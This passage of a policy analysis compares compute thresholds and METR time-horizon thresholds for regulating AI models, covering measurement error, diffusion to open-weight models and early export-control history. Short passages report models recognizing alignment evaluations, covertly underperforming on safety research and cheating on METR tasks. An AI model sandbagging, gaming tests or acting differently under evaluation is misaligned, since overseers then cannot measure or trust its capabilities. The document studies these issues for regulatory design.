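Anthropic proposes lowering the line to 10^25 to address under-inclusion. With a halving time of eight months, this roughly restores the coverage that 10^26 had in October 2023, though the line is still somewhat high. With a halving time of 14 months, the equivalent line for December 2026 would be 1.5 × 10^25, so 10^25 would be slightly too low. 10^25 is therefore a defensible choice for a law that aims to hold the 2023 level of capability constant.

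Sacks judges the same number by its distance from the frontier. EconoTimes reports that the leading models now use roughly 10^27 operations, so a 10^25 line would cover models trained with a hundredth as much compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. On those figures, lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring in 53 more models.

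Three hypothetical models show why both complaints are sound. Model A is a leading system trained with 10^27 operations. Model B is as capable but took only 6 × 10^25, because its developer had better methods and a good teacher model. Model C is a startup's harmless customer-service model, far less capable than either, but trained with 8 × 10^25 operations because its methods were less efficient. A 10^26 line covers only A, while a 10^25 line covers all three. No compute line can cover A and B without also covering C, because C used more compute than B.

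Whether to lower the line depends more on how common such cases are than on whether they exist. Lowering it is clearly worthwhile if most models between 10^25 and 10^26 resemble B, but if nearly all of them resemble C, it adds many harmless models for each dangerous one it catches. The Claude disclosure puts several models like B in or near that range, but doesn't show how many startups also have models there.

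The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's proposal are a partial remedy, since C's developer would have no obligations until its revenue or spending exceeded the threshold. That answers much of Sacks's objection about small companies in the short run. It is a weaker answer to the prediction that the bill will "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley, because AI revenues and budgets are also growing quickly.

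The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. In the October post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if it applied only to true frontier companies. With a strict enough test of company size, the compute threshold would matter less to startups, and lowering it would mainly catch efficient models from large companies, which is the gap McCandlish described. However, a small company with a model like B would not be covered.

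### Where 10^26 would move in two years

The earlier comparison of moving lines assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months and that the largest runs grow fourfold each year. At those rates, a line set at 10^26 in December 2026 would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 by December 2028 to hold capability constant, or rise to 1.6 × 10^27 to follow the frontier.

Both rates are uncertain. Across the range from Ho and colleagues, the lower figure could be from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimated that pre-training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year, and with fivefold growth the higher figure would be 2.5 × 10^27.

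| | Line that holds capability constant | Line that follows the frontier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow efficiency gains (14 months), fourfold growth | 3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | about 50 |
| Central case (8 months), fourfold growth | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 128 |
| Fast efficiency gains (5 months), fivefold growth | 3.6 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 | about 700 |

Better estimates of the halving time would narrow the range in the first column, but the two lines would still differ. Even if training methods stopped improving and the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, the line that follows the frontier would end up 16 times higher than the one that holds capability constant.

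## What a time-horizon line would still miss

As capable models take less compute to train, they fall below a fixed compute line, but that can't put them below a time-horizon line. A distilled student model is tested directly, so nobody has to decide how much of its teacher's training compute to count. A time-horizon line would also very probably cover the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations.

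A time-horizon line could still miss a capable system if the test scored the system too low or if nobody tested it. METR has documented many of these weaknesses in its own measurements.

### Tasks too short for the strongest systems

A test can locate a model's time horizon only if the model fails a fair number of the tasks, and by early 2026 the strongest models failed too few of METR's. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but about a dozen of them. Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, but the estimate's range extended up to 60 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artifact.

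In May 2026 METR warned on its measurements page that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. It also had not published time horizons for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Longer tasks are hard to make. METR and Epoch AI built a set called MirrorCode, but *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes a METR employee as saying that models had partly mastered it before it was finished. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer weeks. One success doesn't establish a 50% success rate, and the employee called these tasks less representative than METR's usual ones. Still, a 24-hour line would have excluded Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, even though it could do at least some tasks far longer than 24 hours.

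METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. They include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. So METR can again say something about models with horizons beyond 16 hours. But METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

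If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 100-fold in two years. A test that reaches 40 hours today would then have to reach 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work, and somebody would have to time people on tasks of that length or estimate how long they take. METR already estimates many task lengths. It had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its second task set.

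The ceiling matters little if the law sets a low fixed line. A model that solves nearly every task is clearly above eight hours, even if nobody knows whether its horizon is 12 hours or 60. The ceiling becomes a problem if a legislature chooses a high line, perhaps to exempt ordinary products, because the test is least reliable at long horizons.

### A model on both sides of the line

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, shows how uncertain a single measurement can be. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the second task set, gives the model a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% range from 170 to 729. An eight-hour line, at 480 minutes, falls within that range.

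| Figure that the law compares with eight hours | Opus 4.5 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 2 hours 50 minutes | No |
| Central estimate | 5 hours 20 minutes | No |
| Top of the range | 12 hours 9 minutes | Yes |

If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model's true horizon has roughly a one-in-six chance of being above eight hours. A rule that used the top of the range would cover this model, but it would also cover much weaker ones, such as GPT-5, which has a central estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes and a range that extends to exactly eight hours.

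The published range leaves out some uncertainty because METR's method treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data without that assumption, and the ranges became 14% wider. METR also ignores people's failed attempts when it works out a task's length. Taking them into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A 47% increase would put Opus 4.5 at 470 minutes, 10 minutes below the line.

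By contrast, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that errors in task lengths may inflate the 50% horizons of frontier models, and that removing the effect could lower them by about 30%, though anything from zero to 60% is possible. A 30% cut would put Opus 4.5's horizon at 224 minutes. Reasonable people could therefore put the same model's horizon at under four hours or at nearly eight without running any new tests.

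In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, one of its main developers at METR said they had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The developer put more trust in the long-run trend than in the figure for any particular model. ErnestScribbler's results support that view, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend gives forecasters what they need, but it doesn't solve the problem for legislators, because a statute has to classify one model at a time.

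### When the test changes and the model doesn't

For its second task set, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It then measured some of the same models again.

| Model | First task set (minutes) | Second task set (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

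Under a three-hour line, GPT-5 would have become a covered model because METR improved its test. The new estimates generally fall within the ranges of the old ones, so the two sets don't contradict each other. But METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that this slightly changes what it is estimating.

Freezing the test would prevent this, but a frozen test becomes less reliable over time. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers could train on them, deliberately or not. When METR left those tasks out, most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about seven, which is below an eight-hour line. METR thinks the model's high scores on the public tasks are legitimate. A regulator would still have to decide which figure to use, and a company near the line would have good reason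 to argue about it.

The software around the model seems to matter less. In early 2026 METR replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the first task set, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, which would put it below a 90-minute line, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of the change was chance, although o3 and GPT-4o did do better with the old software. On the second task set, the old and new software gave nearly the same results for the three models METR compared. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also reports no significant difference when METR tried Opus 4.5 with Claude Code.

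Spending on computation could matter more. METR has tried to give models enough computation that more would not help, and its reviewers check whether a model ran short of tokens. Providing that much computation becomes expensive as tasks lengthen. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If it is right, a tight spending cap would hold back some models much more than others and understate what those models can do when a user spends freely.

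### Software and other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model's time horizon on other kinds of work can be very different. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks and from separate data for self-driving cars. Some of the data were rough, and METR warns against relying on any single benchmark's result.

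| Kind of work | Horizon of the leading models | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving, on Tesla's system | Estimated by a different method | Doubles about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful figure | None |

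A model with a time horizon of 100 minutes on software tasks would have a horizon of between 1 and 2.5 minutes on computer-use tasks. If the computer-use horizon doubled every four months, it would take about two years to reach 100 minutes.

The choice of tasks can decide whether the law covers a model. In June 2025, Peters applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity and found that the best models had a horizon of six minutes with one attempt per task (*Extending cyber task horizons*, 2025). METR had measured o3, released two months earlier, at about an hour and a half on its own tasks. A one-hour line would have covered o3 on METR's tasks but no model on Peters's.

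The more dangerous gap is that a time-horizon line would miss specialized systems. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery model that researchers turned toward toxic molecules, designs chemicals and can't attempt a programming task, so it has no time horizon for a law to measure. A general model would get a score, but that score, like a broad index, could hide an unusual strength in biology.

A separate time horizon for biology would help a regulator only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, which isn't always so. In METR's study, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is almost useless as a measure of the model's ability. METR excludes a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies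 the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Even in software, time horizon tracks ability unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They modeled the relationship between human completion time and task difficulty as a curve instead of a straight line, and found the curve nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legal line drawn at ten minutes would separate models of nearly equal ability. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship at longer times will continue past 30 hours, where METR's second task set ended.

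Some critics argue that the horizons overstate the length of tasks models can complete in real work, even in software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success, derived from benchmark scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam's ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes on the companies' own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

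If anything, this gap between tests and real work makes a software-based line cover models that are less useful than their horizons suggest. It doesn't make the line miss dangerous models. But if a regulator responded to the criticism by making the test more realistic without changing the eight-hour line, a model whose horizon fell from 26.7 hours to 12 minutes would be far below it, and the law might cover nobody.

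### Gains after the test and groups of agents

A test result shows how a model performed on one day, with one set of tools and a certain number of attempts. People keep finding ways to get better performance from the same model afterwards.

The simplest method is to try again. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time, but it failed every attempt at about a third of them. Retrying could therefore raise its success rate on tasks near its horizon to about two thirds, if the user can recognize a correct answer. Under the simplified formula given earlier, a model with twice the horizon would do about as well on a single attempt. With retries, a model that tested at five hours could thus be about as useful as one that tested at ten.

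Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task are not independent. In METR's data, the attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they were independent. The earlier calculation, in which ten attempts raised a success rate from 20% to 89%, therefore overstates the gain from repeated attempts at tasks like these.

Better tools can also remove a weakness that was holding a model back. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. Fixing this after release could lengthen the horizon a great deal if it were the only problem, but it probably isn't, because models also did badly on a second benchmark where clicking accuracy may not explain the failures.

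The measure is harder to apply to groups of agents. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. That definition is sensible for research, but the work of searching a large program for security flaws can also be divided into short pieces. A thousand agents with one-hour horizons might get through most of it in an afternoon, even though each would be far below an eight-hour line.

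Dividing the work helps less when every piece has to succeed. A project of 20 pieces, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds only 12% of the time unless somebody catches the errors. METR's usual tests can't measure how well a group of agents catches errors, because the tasks are self-contained and require no collaboration. A regulator could test the whole group of agents that a company sells as a product, but customers can assemble larger groups of their own.

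Models may also recognize tests or underperform in them. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported the same year that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

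### Duties during training

A horizon line can't govern the training run itself, because nobody can test a finished model until the run is over. Developers can, however, test partly trained versions and forecast the final model's capability. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not what reinforcement learning will add. Techkoll reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a matching acceleration, so a regulator who had forecast capability from loss alone would have expected faster progress than either index recorded.

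Better tests can't fix this, so duties that apply during the training run would still need a compute or spending threshold. Even for duties that apply after the run, the test would have to happen before the company starts using the model internally.

### Safety margins and repeated testing

Defenders of a capability line can answer many of these objections by proposing to set the line below the dangerous level and test often. METR does something similar in its risk assessments. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended the time-horizon trend to estimate the most capable model OpenAI might have within six months, and asked whether even that model would be dangerous.

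Suppose the legislature wants to be fairly sure of catching any model with a true horizon of eight hours. If horizons double every four months and companies test every six months, a developer's models could improve by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.8, between tests. The legislature would therefore have to set the line at about 2 hours 50 minutes. Measurement error lowers it further. The top of the range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, and allowing for an error of that size brings the line down to about 75 minutes, which OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, would exceed. With monthly tests and the same allowance for error, the line could be about three hours. That is a strong argument for frequent testing, but each test takes METR at least a week or two.

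Forecasts can also be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra had reached roughly a work week by November.

Requiring a higher success rate would not make the line more dependable. METR estimates in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. If even 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

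Defenders of a time-horizon line can best answer the concern about underperformance by examining how a model got its score. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. That evidence is useful only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing and the developer answers honestly.

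Margins work well against measurement errors, which are also the least harmful kind. A model just below the line is nearly as capable as one just above it, so misclassifying it does little harm. These errors also matter less for the frontier as time passes. If time horizons double every four months, the leading model's horizon grows from eight hours to 64 within a year, a much larger change than a twofold error.

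A time-horizon line will miss a system that is dangerous at something the test doesn't measure, however large the safety margin. For example, lowering the line on a test of software tasks from eight hours to one would not catch a model that only designs molecules. This gap won't necessarily grow over time, and a separate test for each serious danger could close much of it.

The failures most likely to grow depend on what people do with a model after the test. As computation gets cheaper, more users can afford long answers, repeated attempts and large groups of agents, while the model's official horizon stays the same. Underperformance in tests may also grow if more capable models get better at recognizing when they are being tested. Retesting models already on sale, with the best tools and a generous budget, would catch some of these gains. Retesting would help least with cheap models that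 individually test far below the line, and lowering the line enough to cover them would also cover many ordinary products.

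## How soon ordinary products cross a fixed time-horizon line

Ordinary products can also cross a fixed time-horizon line, because the systems on sale keep improving. METR has measured enough models since 2023 to check part of this claim against what has already happened.

If an "ordinary" product is any system the public can buy, almost any time-horizon line covers ordinary products from the start, because the leading models are themselves commercial products. OpenAI, for example, sold access to o3, the first model with a time horizon clearly above one hour, from the day it came out. A stricter test is whether the line also comes to cover open-weight models and low-priced models, such as the smaller versions that developers sell alongside their flagships.

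### The first models above one hour and eight hours

These are 50% time horizons on METR's second task set for some of the models that were leading when released. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and later models include a correction METR made in March 2026, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Release | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 6 minutes |
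| December 2024 | o1 | 38 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours |

The next table shows how many measured models fixed lines at one hour and eight hours would have covered by each date. A model is counted if it had been released by that date and its central estimate is above the line. For models that METR measured only on its first task set, the count uses the estimate from that set.

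| | One-hour line | Eight-hour line |
|---|---|---|
| First model clearly above | o3, April 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Models above, end of December 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| Models above, end of June 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| Models above, end of December 2025 | 12 | 0 |
| Models above, end of June 2026 | 17 | 2 |
| First open-weight model above | None measured | None measured |
| First low-priced model above | o4-mini, April 2025 | None measured |

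The counts exclude two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of exactly 60 minutes, so whether it counts depends on whether the law covers horizons "above" or "at least" one hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, cheated on METR's tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. All three figures are above eight hours, but METR doesn't consider any of them robust.

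Models crossed the one-hour line quickly. Every closed model METR measured that came out after June 2025 was above it, and the last one below it was a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 40 minutes. Far fewer models had crossed the eight-hour line by mid-2026. Flagship models that OpenAI and Google released in February and March 2026 were still below it, at about six hours.

The low-priced entry for one hour is o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released on the same day as o3. METR estimated its time horizon at 78 minutes on the first task set, and recorded spending about a quarter as much on o4-mini's test runs as on o3's. A one-hour line therefore covered a cheap product as soon as it clearly covered an expensive one, though the range around o4-mini's estimate starts at 35 minutes.

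Models would have crossed these lines later if the lines had required a higher success rate. In Metavert's figures, the first model above one hour at 80% success is GPT-5.2, with 66 minutes. It came out in December 2025, about eight months after o3 passed one hour at 50%. By June 2026, the best measured figure at 80% was about three hours, still short of eight.

### Where the measurements stop

The empty cells come from gaps in testing, so such models may still exist. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, since it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI. The list omits some recent models, so the true counts for mid-2026 may be higher.

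The gaps in METR's measurements are much larger for ordinary systems than for frontier ones. METR has measured eight open-weight models released since the start of 2024, all on its first task set. The post *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models. METR has measured no Chinese models on its second task set, as louismegatron pointed out in a LessWrong post, although Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. It also hasn't measured any small, cheap model comparable to o4-mini on that set.

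Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, came closest to the one-hour line without crossing it. METR measured its time horizon at 58 minutes. A rise of about 4% would have taken it past an hour, and o3 and GPT-5 both gained much more than that on the second task set. But METR never published a second measurement for Kimi, so the table cell stays empty. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half the EU's compute threshold.

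The table leaves out METR's November 2026 results, from Kinniment and colleagues, because they come from a different test. GPT-6 Astra, with a time horizon of about a work week, would be above both lines.

The dates in the table are also release dates. According to Metavert's summary of METR's report covering February and March 2026, METR judged that companies' best internal models probably already had time horizons of 16 hours or more. The best public model had a horizon of about 12 hours. A law that applied before internal use would have covered some systems before the dates in the table.

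### A formula for the lag

Diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in any system and its arrival in cheap or open-weight systems. For time horizons, the lag follows from how far ordinary systems trail the frontier and how fast the frontier moves.

Suppose the frontier horizon doubles every d months and ordinary systems always have a horizon r times shorter. When the frontier reaches a line L, ordinary systems are at L/r. They reach L when the frontier reaches r × L, which takes log2(r) more doublings. So

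lag = d × log2(r).

METR estimates d at 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. If ordinary systems have horizons one-eighth as long as the frontier's, then r is 8 and the lag is log2(8) × 4.3 = 3 × 4.3, or about 13 months.

The height of the line doesn't appear in the formula. Raising the line from one hour to eight delays the crossing dates for frontier and ordinary systems equally, so ordinary systems still follow 13 months behind. A legislature can delay wide coverage by choosing a higher number, but that doesn't lengthen the interval between covering the first model and covering ordinary ones.

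The formula also converts a measurement error into months. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human completion times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the crossing dates by 4.3 × log2(2.3), or about five months, without changing the lag.

### Checking the formula against METR's open-weight results

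METR's first task set includes three open-weight models from 2025 with time horizons long enough to test the formula. The test uses the doubling time measured on that task set since 2023, which is 165 days, or 5.4 months.

| Open-weight model | Horizon | Best closed model at the time | r | Lag from formula | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 31 minutes | o3, 94 minutes | 3.0 | 8.6 months | 5.7 to 7.2 months |
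| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 45 minutes | Grok 4, 109 minutes | 2.4 | 6.9 months | 5.3 to 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 58 minutes | GPT-5, 138 minutes | 2.4 | 6.8 months | 6.7 to 8.4 months |

The observed lag is a range because no closed model had exactly the same horizon as Kimi K2 Thinking. It came out 8.4 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a slightly shorter horizon of 56 minutes, and 6.7 months after o3, which had a much longer one.

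The formula's prediction falls within the range for two of the models and is a month or more too high for the third. That is good agreement for such a simple rule, although there are only three models and each estimate is uncertain. The observed lags are well short of 13 months because the frontier horizon was only two or three times that of the best open-weight models, whereas an r of 8 describes a more ordinary system.

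METR may have overestimated the lags. It spent only about one workday finding good settings for each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested, less than for some earlier models, and it thought better software might improve their performance.

Users can also close part of the gap by retrying a task. Louismegatron argues that two runs of a Chinese model often match one run of the leading American model and still cost less. Under the simplified curve given earlier, where the chance of success is h / (h + t), two independent attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success on tasks 2.4 times as long as h, which is also the gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5. The real gain is smaller because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, attempts are not independent. Retrying would not change the model's official horizon, so the law could treat the two systems differently even where their users got similar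 results.

### How far open-weight models trailed in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, the first model measured with a time horizon above eight hours, came out on 5 February 2026. If open-weight models had trailed it by the lags in METR's 2025 results, one would have crossed the eight-hour line between mid-July and mid-October. No METR time horizon is known for any open-weight model released in 2026, so the evidence on whether one did comes from other tests.

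Most of those tests put the lag at between four and seven months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models on its Capabilities Index by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, so the gap had not narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives longer lags for particular skills. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October.

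GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led in cybersecurity. Epoch AI reported that the model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. An open-weight model can therefore have a serious ability and still be half a year behind.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on coding, web search and similar work, and found that Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. That trend rests on three points, each era was measured with different tests, and Epoch AI's figures from late 2025 to mid-2026 don't show the same narrowing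 of the gap.

The choice of test matters most clearly for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on Epoch AI's index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to agents and short coding problems. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind, and suspected that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use. Cloutier and colleagues likewise preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 could score higher on their tests.

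Scaling01's preliminary calculation gives Kimi K3, an open-weight model, an index score of 155.5, almost the same as the 155.3 that Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have slightly higher index scores than Kimi K3, but METR measured all three at under seven hours. Kimi K3's score is therefore not enough to conclude that an open-weight model crossed the eight-hour line in July.

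An earlier case suggests that the index understates how far open-weight models lag in time horizon. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both score about 142, and the DeepSeek model came out three months later. But its time horizon was 31 minutes, compared with 56 minutes for Claude, and on METR's tasks it was six or seven months behind. The lag for a time-horizon line is therefore probably longer than the four-month average, and the six to eight months from METR's own tests is a better guide.

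With d at 4.3 months, lags of four to eight months correspond to an r of about 1.9 to 3.6. These figures are for the best open-weight model at each date. Most open models are further behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, and only 23 of them beat every earlier one.

Models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by more. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they matched frontier performance within a year. The upper end of that range, 12 months, corresponds to an r of about 7 and is close to the 13-month example.

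### How fast the price falls

Closed models also become ordinary as the same performance gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves every 3.2 months.

If a task costs $10 in computing when a model can first do it, the same result would cost about 77 cents after one year and six cents after two. A product that only a few companies could afford to offer at $10 a task might be a free feature at six cents.

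Some prices have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year.

Both figures concern benchmark scores. No one is known to have calculated how fast the cost of a fixed time horizon falls, and that rate could be quite different. A science question takes one answer, while an eight-hour task may take an agent hundreds of steps, and a low-priced model that makes slightly more mistakes at each step can fail the whole task. The delay for a low-priced model can be close to zero at one hour, as it was for o4-mini. Nobody has published a measurement of that delay at eight hours.

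### Counting models, systems or companies

The number of things a line covers also depends on whether the law counts models or systems. A model is the trained program. A system is a product built on a model, with its own instructions, tools and limits. One company may develop a model that thousands of others build into their products, such as coding assistants, tutoring apps or tools for answering customers' emails.

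The last row of this table is hypothetical and assumes that 1,000 products use each model, because there is no known public count. The other rows are for the one-hour line and use METR's measurements.

| What the law counts | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that developed a model above one hour | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Models above one hour | 4 | 12 | 17 |
| Systems, at 1,000 per model | 4,000 | 12,000 | 17,000 |

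During the year to June 2026, the number of models above the one-hour line more than quadrupled, while the number of companies with a model above it rose from two to four and then levelled off. OpenAI and Anthropic had seven models each, Google had two and xAI had one. Anthropic made both of the models above eight hours. Existing state laws place duties on developers, so a one-hour line in such a law would have brought many products but very few new companies under it.

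The number of companies may rise. If Kimi K2 Thinking had scored three minutes higher, Moonshot would have been the fifth. Open-weight models also make it less clear which company counts as responsible, because a business can offer a model it did not develop. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts such models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A law that covered everyone who offers a model above the line would apply to hosts like Fireworks, and perhaps to any business that runs a downloaded copy for its customers.

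Counting systems is hardest, because a system's horizon can differ from its model's. An email tool that can only choose among ten prepared replies can't do any of METR's programming tasks, even if the model inside it has a 12-hour horizon. A coding product with good tools may do better than the same model did in METR's test. To classify systems accurately, a regulator would have to test each one. At METR's minimum of about a week per evaluation, a single team would need more than 300 years to test 17,000 systems.

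The regulator could avoid this by assuming that every system has the same time horizon as its model. That requires no extra testing, but the law would then cover the email tool as well as the coding product. If the law's duties concern how a developer trains and secures a model, the developer can carry them out once for all the products built on it, and extra products add little cost. But if each product needs its own safety report, the cost rises with every new customer, even in a year when no new model crosses the line.

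## What happened when the United States controlled computers by speed

American export controls on computers also imposed obligations on each sale, so the work they required grew with the number of customers. For about 15 years, until 2006, they applied to machines above a calculated speed. They were meant to keep powerful computers out of foreign programs that designed nuclear weapons and missiles or broke codes. They are the closest historical test of a fixed performance threshold, because ordinary computers kept getting faster while the threshold stayed the same until the government changed it.

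### The measure and its thresholds

The unit was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula combined the speed of a machine's processors with the length of the numbers they handled. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, explains that a machine's rating depended only on its hardware, whatever program it ran. A manufacturer could therefore calculate the rating before selling any machines. In February 2000 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports (CCRE), rated an unreleased Intel chip at 6,132 MTOPS in *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*. It rated a server with four of the chips at 23,731, slightly less than four times as much.

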